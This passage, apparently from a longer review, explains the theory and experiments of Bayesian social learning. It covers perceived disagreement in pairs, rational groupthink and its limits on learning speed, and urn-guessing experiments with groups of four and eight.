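Evdokimov and Garfagnini define *perceived disagreement* as the difference between a person's own belief and their estimate of their partner's belief. In the basic version of the experiment, their regressions imply that perceived disagreement averaged about 11 percentage points for someone who scored four out of seven. The actual difference averaged about 31 percentage points if the partner's score was two higher or lower.

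Higher scorers perceived less disagreement with their partners but did not actually disagree less. Actual disagreement depended on how far apart the two scores were. About half the time, people who scored above the median assumed their partner's belief was exactly the same as their own, compared with 29% of the time for those below it. Since high scorers reacted more strongly to the balls than most people, they should usually have expected a partner to be less sure than they were.

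Part of the gap between perceived and actual disagreement comes from how the researchers measured it. The payment rule rewarded people for stating the average of what they thought their partner might believe. Someone at 70% who thought their partner was equally likely to be at 50% or 90% would do best to answer 70%. Their perceived disagreement would be recorded as zero, even though they knew the two of them were 20 points apart. Some subjects may have been more aware of disagreement than their answers suggest. This explanation works less well for the high scorers, who had reason to expect lower numbers from their partners.

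More evidence did not solve the problem. Over the 30 balls, actual disagreement grew by about five points in the basic version and when people learned that their partner had scored in the top half on the test, yet people became less likely to expect any disagreement. In a related experiment by the same researchers, people's estimates of others' beliefs did not become more accurate even after 300 public signals.

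People who learned that their partner scored in the bottom half on the test expected about three points more disagreement, while learning that the partner scored in the top half made no clear difference. In an added treatment, people received information about their own performance, and only 18% of their estimates exactly matched their own beliefs, compared with 44% in the basic version. Their estimates were also much noisier, so the drop may reflect confusion as much as insight.

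Evdokimov and Garfagnini attribute the results to overconfidence and to people projecting their own way of thinking onto others. *Do Others Believe the Same?* (2023) reports a similar pattern in another urn experiment, where participants on average expected others to reach the same posterior as they did, whether or not they had started from the same prior.

People who disagree without noticing it are under less pressure to reach consensus, because that pressure depends on learning each other's opinions. Someone who assumes that the other person agrees has little reason to ask. Their two posteriors then never become common knowledge, so Aumann's theorem does not imply that they are equal.

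Watching each other's choices may not reveal the problem either. The people at 76% and 55% would both guess orange, and each could conclude from the other's guess that they think alike. The difference could still matter if they had to decide whether to make a joint investment that pays off only when the urn is orange and both invest. If each needs to be at least 70% sure to invest, the first person may invest, expecting the second to do the same, and lose money.

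Learning that they disagree would give people a reason to reconsider, but they could instead conclude that the other person is bad at the task, as some of Andreoni and Mylovanov's subjects may have done when they saw the totals. Evdokimov and Garfagnini's subjects never faced this choice because they did not see their partner's answers. In a separate experiment, *Individual vs. Social Learning* (2020), Evdokimov and Garfagnini did let partners see each other's past choices, while both kept receiving new private signals.

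## When new private signals keep arriving: theory and experiments with pairs (2014 to 2026)

In the network experiments, each subject drew one ball at the start and could then learn only from other people, but outside the laboratory, evidence usually keeps arriving. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of shop owners who sell the same new product in different places. Each owner learns about demand from their own customers and can see the others' prices, but not how many customers the others get.

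In the urn version, everyone draws a new ball from the same urn in every round, guesses which urn it is, and then sees the others' guesses but not their balls. Even someone who ignored the others would eventually draw enough balls to identify the urn, so perfect Bayesians all end up agreeing on the right answer. The open questions are how long this takes and how much they gain from watching one another.

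Group members would gain a lot if they could state exact probabilities instead of only guessing red or green. In a pair, each new statement would reveal the colour of the speaker's latest ball. A guess reveals less because it can stay the same while the evidence behind it changes a great deal.

### How two people get stuck

Suppose two myopic Bayesians are drawing from the 60% urns and the green urn is in use. Each draws a red ball first and then three green ones. When the evidence is balanced, they keep their last guess. The numbers in the table are log-odds for the red urn.

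| Round | Ball each draws | Evidence from own balls | Evidence from the other's earlier guesses | Guess | Evidence from all balls drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 0.405 | none | Red | 0.81 |
| 2 | Green | 0 | 0.405 | Red | 0 |
| 3 | Green | −0.405 | 0.405 | Red | −0.81 |
| 4 | Green | −0.81 | 0.405 | Green | −1.62 |

The first guess reveals a red ball. The guesses in rounds two and three reveal nothing, because each person would have guessed red whatever they had drawn. By round three the pair has drawn four green balls and two red ones, so the green urn is 69% likely, but both people still guess red. Someone working alone with the same balls would have switched to green in that round.

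If someone's fourth ball had been red, they would have guessed red again in round four. The other person could then rule out a run of three green balls, which is much more likely to come from the green urn. This adds about 0.18 to the evidence for red. After that, each repeated wrong guess either adds nothing or makes the wrong urn look slightly more likely, so it takes more and more green balls to change anyone's mind.

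The trouble arises when the two people, Ann and Ben, can each see the other's guesses. Suppose Ben draws as in the table and Ann's fourth ball is red, so her four balls cancel out. If Ben cannot see Ann's guesses, he switches to green in round three. Ann sees this, infers that he has drawn one red ball and two green ones, and correctly guesses green in round four. If Ben can see her guesses, he stays with red in round three because she first guessed red, and she then stays with red in round four because he has kept guessing red.

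### Speed of learning

Theorists compare these arrangements by how quickly wrong guesses become rare. The *speed of learning* is r if the chance of a wrong guess in round t shrinks roughly like e^(−rt) when t is large. Formally, r is the limit of −ln(chance of a wrong guess in round t)/t as t grows.

For someone working alone with balls of accuracy p, each further round eventually multiplies the chance of a mistake by about 2√(p(1 − p)). The chance therefore falls by about 2% per round with 60% balls, 13% with 75% balls and 40% with 90% balls. The corresponding speeds are 0.020, 0.144 and 0.511.

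If n people show each other every ball, after t rounds each has seen as many balls as one person alone would see in nt rounds, so they learn n times as fast. People who see only each other's guesses cannot learn faster than they would with this full pooling.

The speed describes the long run and leaves out factors that can matter a lot in early rounds. Its advantage is that it depends only on the private signals, not on the prior or the payoff for a correct guess.

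### Watching and being watched

Harel and colleagues work out the speed by asking how likely everyone is to be wrong in every round so far. The calculation is simplest when the private signals follow a Normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, instead of coming in two colours. Let the speed of someone working alone be 1. In these units, a person's own signals add 4 per round, on average, to the log-odds for the truth. The chance that they have added less than c per round by round t shrinks at the rate

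(4 − c)²/16

With c = 0 this gives 1, as it should, because someone working alone is wrong when their own log-odds favour the wrong answer.

Suppose Ann watches Ben, who watches nobody. The chance that Ben has been wrong all along shrinks at rate 1. If he keeps making the same guess, Ann should count that as evidence for it, growing by 1 per round, because such a long run would be normal if he were right and very rare if he were wrong. When he is wrong, she is wrong too unless her own signals have added more than 1 per round for the truth. The chance that her signals have fallen short of this shrinks at rate (4 − 1)²/16, or 0.56. Both failures must happen together, so the rates add up to 1.56, which is Ann's speed.

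Now let Ben watch Ann as well. Each of them will abandon a shared wrong guess only when their own signals clear some bar, which rises by c per round. The chance that one of them has stayed below the bar shrinks at rate (4 − c)²/16. That is also the rate at which their silence becomes convincing to the other, so the bar must satisfy

c = (4 − c)²/16

The solution is c = 0.69. The chance that both have stayed below the bar shrinks at twice that rate, 1.37, so neither can learn at a rate above 1.37.

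Ben now wants stronger evidence before he guesses differently from Ann, so she learns less from his guesses. Two people who watch each other therefore learn more slowly than one who watches without being watched, even though all use Bayes' rule perfectly. If Ann and Ben showed each other their signals, their learning speed would be 2.

### Rational groupthink

The same argument works for a group of any size n in which everyone sees everyone's guesses. Each person now learns from the silence of n − 1 others, so the bar satisfies c = (n − 1)(4 − c)²/16. The bar settles at this value because, if it were higher, people would often stay below it even when the group was wrong, so their silence would be weaker evidence and the bar would fall. A lower bar would make silence stronger evidence, which would raise the bar.

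Solving for c gives a limit on the group's speed, again relative to one person alone:

4n/(1 + √n)²

| Group size | Fastest possible speed from seeing guesses | Speed from sharing signals | Largest share of the private evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.37 | 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 4 | 44% |
| 8 | 2.18 | 8 | 27% |
| 100 | 3.31 | 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3.76 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

The limit stays below 4 however large the group, so four people who share their signals will eventually make fewer mistakes than a million people who see only one another's guesses. Harel and colleagues prove that a ceiling exists, whatever the group's size, for any kind of private signal that meets mild conditions, although its value depends on the signals.

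They call the cause *rational groupthink*. Everyone makes the same wrong choice for a long time, even though their own signals have come to favour the right one. If the wrong consensus has lasted long enough, each member's own signals almost certainly point strongly to the right answer. This follows from the rising bar, because private evidence that has grown slowly and stayed just below the bar is much more likely than private evidence that has pointed the wrong way the whole time. Someone working alone, by contrast, guesses wrong only when their own evidence is misleading.

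Rational groupthink has no close equivalent in queues either. In a cascade, a person who follows the crowd against their own signal has drawn only one ball, whereas under rational groupthink they may have collected hundreds of signals that would by themselves convince anyone. The wrong consensus eventually breaks, because someone's private evidence becomes strong enough to outweigh it.

Large groups can still do well under this limit. If a thousand people each draw a ball that points to the right answer 60% of the time and then guess, the majority will almost certainly be right, and everyone can follow it from round two. Adding people with equally good signals always helps in this way at first, but it does not make the remaining mistakes die out much faster.

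To see whether the problem also affects early rounds, Harel and colleagues considered groups in which each signal gets weaker as the group gets larger, so that the group's total evidence per round stays the same. In a large enough group, everyone will almost certainly follow the first-round majority for any fixed number of further rounds. In their example, someone who saw all the first-round signals would be right 84% of the time, and the group can do no better in any of those rounds. If members shared their signals, they would be right about 98% of the time after four rounds.

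### Networks and patience

These calculations assume that everyone sees everyone else's guesses and is myopic. These assumptions simplify the proof, because what everyone has seen is then common knowledge and nobody is trying to influence anyone else. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, drop both assumptions and prove that the speed of learning is still limited. Their result holds in any network where a chain of observation leads from every person to every other, and for people who care about the future as well as the present.

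The proof begins with the imitation argument behind Gale and Kariv's theorem. Because anyone can copy a neighbour, everyone must learn at the same speed. Patient people may accept a worse guess now to learn more later, but Huang and colleagues show that this multiplies their chance of a mistake by at most a constant factor, which does not change the long-run speed of learning.

This common speed cannot exceed twice the log-odds of the strongest possible signal. If it were higher, the guesses a person sees would soon be so reliable that no possible run of private signals could outweigh them. Everyone would then ignore their own signals, the guesses would stop carrying new evidence, and learning could not continue at that speed. With 90% balls, a thousand people learn no faster than ten who share their balls, so at least 99% of the evidence is lost.

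Patience helps less than one might expect. Someone who believes the answer is red could guess green to find out whether a partner has enough evidence to disagree. Huang and colleagues cite a result by Dimitri Migrow that, under some assumptions, two forward-looking people who watch each other will not both make their best guess for the present round every time. But guessing against one's belief makes a wrong guess in that round more likely, and increasingly so as people become surer of the answer, so eventually everyone makes their best guess.

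Huang and colleagues also calculated exact results for the first ten rounds on a long line, where each person sees only the neighbour on either side. A person's tenth guess can depend on a hundred signals, which have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, so the calculation needed an algorithm that exploits the shape of the line. For signals between 60% and 90% accurate, people on the line did worse than they would have by seeing the signals of the two nearest people on each side. Such limits on the speed of learning can therefore matter long before anyone is close to certain.

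### A limit that no rule can escape

Perhaps people could do better if they agreed on a cleverer way of guessing. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, imagines a planner who can tell everybody what to guess in every situation, without worrying whether they would want to. Even then, someone in the group must learn no faster than a fixed limit. With balls of accuracy p and two possible urns, the limit is

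(2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p))

Brandl's limit on the speed of learning is the average amount that one person's own ball adds to the log-odds for the truth. For 75% balls the limit is 0.549, which is less than four times the speed of a person alone. When signals are weak, this limit is much tighter than the earlier one for networks. For 60% balls, Huang and colleagues' formula allows a speed up to 40 times that of one person, while Brandl's allows about four times.

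The limit applies to the slowest learner, because a planner can easily help some people at others' expense. If half the group guessed the colour of their latest ball in every round, the other half would see all those balls and learn very quickly, but the first half would never learn.

The planner cannot help everyone because a guess should both be correct and inform the others. Suppose everyone has been guessing red. If the urn is red, fast learning requires that people almost never switch, so only very unusual sequences of balls may lead them to guess green. But a 60% ball is at most 1.5 times as likely under one urn as under the other, so sequences that are rare enough with the red urn are also rare with the green one. If the rule for switching is too strict, there is a real chance that nobody will ever switch when the urn is green. The group would then stay wrong forever, which is worse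 than learning slowly.

Brandl also shows that a planner can get as close to the limit as desired if the group is large enough and the signals are independent. When everyone sees everyone, a simple rule achieves this. After 10,000 draws from a 60% urn, a person should have about 2,000 more balls of one colour than the other. Under the rule, people whose difference is close to that, say at least 1,800, follow their own balls, and everyone else follows the most popular guess of the last round. Selfish people would not keep to this rule, because each of them would do better by always following the most popular guess. If they all did that, the guesses would stop containing new evidence.

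The limit disappears if the task allows two correct guesses for each urn, such as "scarlet" and "crimson" for the red one. People can then guess the urn they believe in and use the shade to show which ball they have just drawn. The limit therefore depends on each urn having only one correct guess, which prevents people from signalling a draw without changing the urn they guess.

*On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) studies people who guess one after another. A planner decides what each newcomer learns about earlier guesses and can pay newcomers to guess against the crowd. For the class of signals studied, if the expected total number of wrong guesses would be infinite without the planner, no choice of what to disclose can make it finite. Payments can, but only if the planner has an unlimited budget, even though the amount actually paid out can be arbitrarily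 small.

### What subjects should be compared with

The Bayesian benchmark for this task is well below the accuracy of someone who has seen every ball, because guesses don't reveal all the evidence behind them. Comparing subjects with such a person would fault them for missing evidence they could not have inferred. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) calculate that by round 20 with 60% balls, myopic Bayesians should be right 81% of the time alone, 90% if they see the guesses of seven others, and over 99% if they see all the balls. Two people who showed each other their balls would also reach about 90%, which agrees well with the speed of 2.18 in the table for groups of eight.

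The possible gain is even smaller for pairs. In the same task, Bayesians who see three other people's guesses should be right 86% of the time, so those who see only one other person's guesses should probably be right between 81% and 86% of the time. A good experiment with pairs could easily find little benefit from seeing the other person's guesses, even if the subjects reasoned well.

The benchmark also requires much harder reasoning in pairs than in a queue. To interpret a partner's latest guess, a subject has to work out what the partner would have guessed after seeing different balls, which depends on what the partner has inferred from the subject's own earlier guesses.

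### Pairs in the laboratory

Evdokimov and Garfagnini tested learning in pairs in 2020, using three versions of a task. In the baseline, subjects received a series of private signals about an unknown state and tried to choose the matching action, without seeing anyone else's choices. In the one-way version, they also saw the earlier choices of someone from the baseline. In the mutual version, two subjects saw each other's earlier choices.

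This is close to the comparison between Ann watching Ben and the two watching each other. In the one-way version, the observed person's choices depend only on their own signals, so those choices are easier to interpret and should contain more evidence.

Subjects' beliefs and choices became more accurate over time, but observing another person did not make them more accurate. Evdokimov and Garfagnini also estimated how much of the available information subjects extracted from a partner's choices. The median was about 20% when observation was one-way and 1.6% when it was mutual.

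Some of these results fit the theory. Accuracy should rise over time even for people who ignore everyone else, because their own signals accumulate. Observing a single partner should improve accuracy only modestly, and the lack of a clear improvement does not prove that observation had no effect. Subjects should also learn less from a partner who is watching them.

The shortfall is larger than Bayesian theory predicts. Perfect Bayesians would extract all the information in a partner's choices, so both figures are much too low by that standard. Bayesians would also learn less from those choices than from the partner's signals, but the gap would be smaller than the one observed. In the long-run calculation with Normal signals, a one-way watcher learns 56% as much from the partner's choices as from seeing the signals directly. In the urn task, the partner's first guess alone reveals a whole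 ball, which is 5% of what the partner draws in a 20-round game. It is hard to see how someone who used even that first guess properly could end up at 1.6%.

Rational groupthink also doesn't explain the drop from 20% to 1.6% very well, because it requires people to hold back their own evidence out of trust in the others. The typical subject took almost nothing from the partner and so must have chosen mainly on their own signals. Their choices should therefore have been nearly as informative as those of someone in the baseline. Subjects in the mutual version seem to have seen useful choices and not used them.

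Evdokimov and Garfagnini found an error specific to mutual observation. Subjects treated a partner's choices as independent of their own earlier choices, which is a form of correlation neglect.

In the urn example, someone who gives every guess by a Bayesian partner the same small weight can go badly wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben both guess red first, and Ben then guesses red twice more before switching to green. Ann should infer that he has drawn one red ball and three green ones. She can learn nothing from his two middle guesses but a great deal from the switch. If she counts guesses instead, she sees three for red and one for green and concludes that Ben's evidence favours red. Equal weighting thus gives too much weight to repetition and too little to changes of mind. This may be one reason why people can follow their partners to some extent and still learn hardly anything from them.

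The error of treating partners' choices as independent did little harm in the experiment if most partners paid little attention to what they saw, because their choices were then nearly independent. It would do more harm to subjects whose partners closely followed their choices.

Another experiment by the same two researchers, *Higher-order learning* (2022), suggests that people find this kind of reasoning difficult even when it is their only task. According to the University of Surrey's profile of Umberto Garfagnini, it had three players. The first reported beliefs about a state, the second estimated the first's beliefs, and the third estimated the second's estimates. These estimates changed more slowly when the signals were private than when they were public, as theory predicts. But they did not become more accurate even after many signals, partly because subjects did not account for how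 the others were learning. A person who cannot predict how a partner reacts to evidence will have trouble inferring that evidence from the partner's choices.

A little distrust might be useful in these groups, because it keeps people's choices tied to their own signals. Brandl describes a result by Itai Arieli and colleagues that queues of people who slightly underestimate the quality of others' signals settle on the wrong choice less often, and learn better, than queues of people who judge the signals correctly. Harel and colleagues conjecture that the same is true when people guess repeatedly. But the distrust has to be mild. The median subject in Evdokimov and Garfagnini's mutual version came so close to ignoring their partner that more informative choices by the partner would have made almost no difference.

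## Groups of four and eight over twenty rounds (2020 to 2026)

Watching a partner did not make Evdokimov and Garfagnini's subjects more accurate. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov and colleagues gave larger groups a similar task, with a new private signal in every round, and these groups did benefit from seeing others' earlier guesses. In some versions, people could also see one another's signals. They then had no need to infer evidence from others' behaviour, so any disagreement had to come from how they used evidence they could all see. The study circulated as a working paper in 2022 and appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2026.

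### The design

The subjects were 606 students at the University of California, San Diego, and Ohio State University. Each played ten games of 20 rounds. At the start of a game, the computer put them in a new group and chose one of the two 60% urns. In each round they guessed which urn it was and then saw a new ball, so everyone made their first guess without any evidence. A table on the screen recorded everything they had seen, so poor memory should not have mattered much.

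Subjects were paid for one round drawn at random from all 200, earning $20 if their guess in that round was correct and $5 if it was wrong. Agranov and colleagues point out that if only the last guess had been paid, subjects who saw only one another's guesses could have spent 19 rounds guessing the colour of their latest ball, which would have shown the others all their evidence, and then made one serious guess at the end. But paying for a random round meant that a wrong guess cost only 7.5 cents on average (a 1 in 200 chance of losing $15), and some subjects may have decided that careful counting was not worth the effort.

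The versions of the experiment differed in what people saw besides their own balls. The last three columns of the table show how often perfect Bayesians would guess correctly.

| What subjects saw | Group size | Subjects | Round 3 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own signals only | 1 | 80 | 60% | 73% | 81% |
| Own signals and others' choices | 4 | 76 | 68% | 79% | 86% |
| Own signals and others' choices | 8 | 136 | 73% | 84% | 90% |
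| Everyone's signals | 8 | 82 | 79% | 96% | over 99% |
| Everyone's signals and choices | 4 | 80 | 71% | 89% | 96% |
| Everyone's signals and choices | 8 | 152 | 79% | 96% | over 99% |

By round 3, someone working alone has seen two balls. The second ball either confirms the first or cancels it out, so they are still right only 60% of the time. In a group of eight who see each other's guesses, each person's second guess reveals their first ball. Everyone therefore knows eight first balls and their own second one, and the majority of these nine balls is right 73% of the time. If all the balls are visible, everyone has seen sixteen and is right 79% of the time.

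After round 3, the choices become harder to interpret and reveal less, for the reasons given in the theory of rational groupthink. The advantage over working alone shrinks from 13 percentage points in round 3 to 9 in round 20. Agranov and colleagues had to simulate this part of the benchmark, assuming that everyone is myopic and that everyone's rationality is common knowledge. They call this a strong requirement and do not base their findings on it. The benchmark needs no such assumptions when all the balls are visible, because a subject only has to count the red and green ones.

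### When Bayesians must agree

If all eight people can see all the balls, they start with the same prior and have the same evidence, so Bayes' rule gives them the same posterior. If red is ahead by even one ball, all eight should guess red. They can split only if the tally is tied, because both guesses are equally good. Ties happen 23% of the time in round 2, when the group has seen eight balls, but only about 0.3% of the time in round 20, when it has seen 152.

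This prediction requires much less of people than Aumann's theorem does, because nobody needs to know what the others think or whether they reason well. Someone who thinks the rest of the group reasons badly should still make the same guess as a Bayesian who trusts everyone, because both see the same balls on the screen. If two people disagree when the tally is not tied, at least one of them has made a mistake.

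When signals stay private, Bayesians need not be unanimous in a given round. If eight of them saw only their own balls, all eight would guess correctly in round 20 in about 19% of games, and they would nearly always split in the rest. Seeing each other's guesses makes agreement more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the second guesses reveal four red balls and four green ones. The public evidence is then balanced, so in round 3 each person should follow their own second ball, and the group will probably split. In later rounds, a person who has drawn an unusually long run of green balls may be right to guess green while the other seven guess red. Disagreement in these groups is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning, and the versions with visible signals provide a much cleaner test.

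### How far the groups agreed

Agranov and colleagues measure agreement by the *consensus rate*, the share of a group that makes the majority guess in a round. For eight people, it ranges from 0.5 (a four-to-four split) to 1 (unanimity). If all eight guessed by tossing a coin, the rate would average 0.64, so a rate slightly above that is not evidence of agreement.

Bayesians who saw everyone's balls would reach a consensus rate of one in round 2 and stay there except when the tally was tied. Even with tied rounds excluded by Agranov and colleagues, the real groups' consensus rates rose over the game but remained well below one. People who could also see one another's choices agreed more, by 9.5 percentage points on average. The difference was 8.9 points in rounds 2 to 10 and 10.0 points in rounds 11 to 20, so it did not fade as evidence accumulated.

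People's guesses when one colour was far ahead give a rough idea of the consensus rate late in the game. In a group of eight, the tally moves towards the true colour by 1.6 balls per round on average, so leads of more than 26 balls occur mostly in the last few rounds. A lead of 27 makes the odds more than 50,000 to 1 in favour of the leading colour. Yet with such leads, people followed the tally in only about 90% of their guesses when they could see the others' choices, and about 86% when they could not. The consensus rate in those rounds was probably close to these figures, which means about one dissenter in a typical group of eight. The rate could have been much higher only if whole groups sometimes guessed against an overwhelming tally.

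A preference for one's own evidence cannot explain dissent of this kind. Suppose someone counts their own balls in full and everyone else's at half their value. By round 20 they have seen 19 balls of their own and 133 of other people's, which still outweigh their own after the discount. This person would pick the wrong urn about 1% of the time, hardly more often than a Bayesian. The discount matters much less here than in the example of two people with five balls between them, because the others have drawn seven times as many balls and all of them are visible. People who guess against a lead of 27 must be misjudging the tally as a whole or paying it little attention.

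### How accurate they were

Accuracy also improved by 5.1 percentage points when choices were visible. Agranov and colleagues mostly report differences like this one, but combining their regressions gives approximate averages over rounds 2 to 20. The table compares these averages with the Bayesian benchmark for the same rounds.

| What subjects saw | Group size | Subjects | Perfect Bayesians |
|---|---|---|---|
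| Own signals only | 1 | 62% | 73% |
| Own signals and others' choices | 4 | 69% | 79% |
| Own signals and others' choices | 8 | 70% | 83% |
| Everyone's signals | 8 | 78% | 93% |
| Everyone's signals and choices | 4 | 76% | 87% |
| Everyone's signals and choices | 8 | 83% | 93% |

People lost about ten points or more in every version, including the one in which they worked alone and only had to notice which colour they had drawn more often. A good part of the shortfall in groups therefore does not come from learning from others. When the screen showed everyone's signals, the shortfall was about 15 points, and showing everyone's choices as well reduced it by about a third.

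By the last round, accuracy was somewhat higher than these averages. Agranov and colleagues fitted a simple model of noisy guessing to the data. It implies that in round 20 people were right about 67% of the time if they saw only their own signals and about 83% of the time if they saw everyone's. A Bayesian would be right 81% and over 99% of the time, respectively. So people who could see 152 balls did only slightly better than a Bayesian would with 19.

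Group majorities did much better than individual members. In rounds with a strict majority, the majority was right more than 90% of the time whether or not people could see one another's choices, and about four percentage points more often when they could. These figures exclude evenly split rounds, which were probably some of the hardest. Still, a simple vote would have brought most groups close to the Bayesian benchmark, and people who could see the others' choices saw the result of such a vote on their screens every round.

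### Why redundant choices help

When everyone's balls are visible, other people's choices contain no further evidence about the urn. A Bayesian can work out the probability of each urn from the balls alone, and learning that six others guessed red does not change it. The Bayesian benchmark is therefore the same whether or not choices are visible.

There were good reasons to expect that seeing the others' choices would make people's decisions worse. By round 20, the choices double the number of items on the screen, from 152 to 304, and people often make worse decisions when they have more to look at. The others' choices are also all based on the same balls, which can lead to correlation neglect, the error that ruined most games in Eyster and colleagues' experiment when four people moved at a time.

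Seeing others' choices helped because people make different mistakes in reading the tally. Agranov and colleagues call a tally weak when neither colour is more than 14 balls ahead. In such rounds, people who saw only the balls followed the tally 73% of the time. If seven people each do this independently, a majority of them will side with the tally about 91% of the time. Someone who is unsure of their own count can therefore do better by looking at the others' guesses, though this wouldn't help a person who never miscounts.

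The gain was smaller than this calculation suggests, and people who also saw the others' guesses followed a weak tally 79% of the time. Those guesses date from the previous round, and the tally may have changed since then. People who watch one another also stop making independent mistakes.

If people use the others' choices to check their own counting, they should rely on them most when the count is hard. Agranov and colleagues found this pattern. When the tally was close, people were much more likely to guess red if many of the others had just done so. When one colour was more than 14 balls ahead, they followed the tally almost regardless of the others. The word "weak" is a little misleading, since a lead of 14 already makes the odds almost 300 to 1. People found these rounds hard, but an exact count would have made most of them easy.

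Round 2 provides another check on the explanation, because the only choices visible then were blind first guesses, which could not help anybody. About 84% of people made the best guess in that round both with and without visible choices, so the two sets of subjects seem to have been about equally good at reading eight balls. The difference between them appeared in later rounds, when the visible choices could reflect the balls people had seen.

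Correlation neglect is also less harmful here than in the adding task. Suppose red is four balls ahead and a subject treats six red guesses by other people as further evidence for red. The subject is counting the same balls twice and will be far too confident, but the best guess is still red. With only two possible guesses, exaggerating the evidence does no harm if it points to the right color. In Eyster and colleagues' task, people had to enter a number, so any double counting made their answer less accurate.

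When a person abandons a minority guess to join the majority, the consensus rate always rises, but accuracy rises only if the majority is right and falls if it is wrong. Since the consensus rate rose by 9.5 points and accuracy by 5.1, roughly a quarter of the extra agreement must have been on the wrong urn. Visible choices made wrong majorities rarer but larger. If everyone only copied others, the guesses would stop reflecting the balls at all. Agranov and colleagues therefore conclude that imitation is useful only in moderation.

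### How strong is this evidence?

The experiment gives strong evidence of an effect on agreement, estimated at 9.5 points with a standard error of 2.8. The effect on accuracy is less certain, because the estimate is 5.1 points with the same standard error, which narrowly misses the 5% threshold for statistical significance. The comparison also rests on only three sessions in which people saw everyone's signals but not their choices.

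The pandemic further complicated the comparison because it closed the laboratory in San Diego, and Agranov and colleagues finished the experiment online with students from Ohio State. All three sessions without visible choices took place online, compared with four of the eight sessions with visible choices. The students also differed somewhat. For example, 31% of those who saw the choices were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 21% of those who did not.

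Neither problem seems large enough to explain the result. People who saw both signals and choices behaved much the same in the laboratory and online. Agranov and colleagues also matched each of the 82 subjects who saw only the signals with a similar subject who saw the choices as well, and the advantage remained.

An earlier experiment with a different design found the same effect. Gilbert and Kogan (2005), in *Learning From The Skills Of Others*, gave people all the information they needed to choose well and varied whether they could see previous players' decisions. Accurate players made only small errors in either case, while inaccurate players did much better when they could see those decisions. The two experiments together are more convincing than one result near the threshold, and miscounting could explain both.

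### When signals stay private

In the other versions, each person saw only their own balls and could learn about the others only from people's choices. Groups of eight that saw one another's choices were right 7.6 points more often than people working alone. The standard error is 1.9 points, so this gain is much clearer than the one from redundant choices. People who saw everyone's balls were right another 7.8 points more often.

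Perfect Bayesians would gain about 10 points on average from seeing seven other people's choices, so the subjects achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain. But the timing of the gains was quite different.

| Gain from seeing others' choices | Subjects | Perfect Bayesians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 2 to 10 | 5 points | 11 points |
| Rounds 11 to 20 | 10 points | 10 points |

Bayesians would gain a lot immediately, because the second guesses reveal seven balls they have not seen. The subjects' second guesses are less informative because some people do not follow even their own ball, so others may reasonably wait before trusting those guesses. By the second half of the game, the subjects gained about as much as Bayesians would, although they started from a lower level.

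In round 13, people who could see the others' choices were already more accurate than people working alone were in round 20, so seeing the choices helped more than drawing seven extra balls. If everyone followed their first ball, the others' second guesses would also reveal seven balls. Agranov and colleagues therefore infer that people learned from later choices as well. That is plausible, but the choices could also help people who misjudge their own balls, as they did when all the balls were visible. Someone who has drawn six red balls and five green ones may lose count and guess green, and a row of red guesses from the others would correct the mistake even if it gave them no new information. The experiment cannot separate this kind of help from real inference about hidden signals.

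Subjects who saw everyone's raw signals did better than those who saw only choices, as the theory predicts, but their advantage fell from 9.6 points in the first half of the game to 6.2 in the second. For Bayesians it would have grown slightly. Subjects apparently found the growing number of balls hard to use, whereas other people's choices already summed up the information, if only roughly. The two sets of subjects also took part at different sites, since those who saw only choices were in the laboratory and those who saw everyone's signals were online.

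### Four people or eight

When everyone's signals and choices were visible, groups of eight were right 6.5 percentage points more often than groups of four. Perfect Bayesians would gain about 6 points from the same change, so the subjects made good use of the extra signals. When people saw only the others' choices, groups of eight did not do measurably better than groups of four (a difference of 0.8 points, with a standard error of 2.2).

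Agranov and colleagues connect this second result with the ceiling on learning speed proved by Harel and colleagues, but warn that the connection is loose because the ceiling concerns the very long run. Over 20 rounds, their Bayesian benchmark still predicts an advantage for larger groups, with 90% correct in round 20 for groups of eight and 86% for groups of four. Averaged over the game, Bayesians would gain between 4 and 5 percentage points from the larger group. The estimated gain for real people is lower, but it is too imprecise to rule out a gain of that size. The data therefore support the claim that four extra people help much less when their signals are hidden, but provide less evidence about whether they help at all.

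Extra people might add little partly because their guesses overlap. Everyone in these groups watches everyone else, so a mistake that spreads in one round appears in the next as seven people's opinion. Such overlap may also explain why people late in a sequence in Dasaratha and He's experiment learned better on sparse networks than on dense ones, although they saw fewer guesses. In groups of eight that watch one another throughout, the benefit of more opinions and the harm from more overlap may roughly cancel out.

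Smaller groups had higher consensus rates, partly because they are more likely to agree by chance. Four people tossing coins would have an average consensus rate of 0.69, compared with 0.64 for eight. When all signals and choices were visible, groups of four were ahead by 4.9 points, which chance might largely explain. When only choices were visible, they were ahead by 9.0 points, which is more than chance can explain. The gap was widest early in the game. Imitation may have been easier then for people in groups of four, because they saw only three other guesses, which agree with one another more often than seven do.

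### Why these groups gained when pairs did not

Evdokimov and Garfagnini found no gain in accuracy when one person watched another, and Agranov and colleagues conclude from the contrast that group size matters. That conclusion is compatible with groups of eight doing no better than groups of four, because going from one other person to three could matter far more than going from three to seven.

Bayesian theory predicts part of the contrast. By round 3, Bayesians gain about 5 points over working alone if they can see one other person's choices, 8 points if they can see three people's and 13 if they can see seven people's. Real people gain less, so the effect in pairs might be only 2 or 3 points. An effect that small would be easy to miss, since even with over 200 subjects, the comparison between groups of eight and people working alone has a standard error of about 2 points. But low statistical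 power does not explain why the typical person in a pair extracted almost none of the information in their partner's choices.

Discounting other people's evidence probably does more damage in pairs than in larger groups. In the face-to-face experiment by Conlon et al., people gave a partner's draws about half the weight of their own. Suppose a person counts each guess from someone else as half a ball. In a pair, the partner's latest guess can then change this person's mind only if their own balls are tied, so they behave almost as if they were alone. In a group of four, three matching guesses are worth one and a half balls and can overturn a lead of one. In a group of eight, seven matching guesses can overturn a lead of three.

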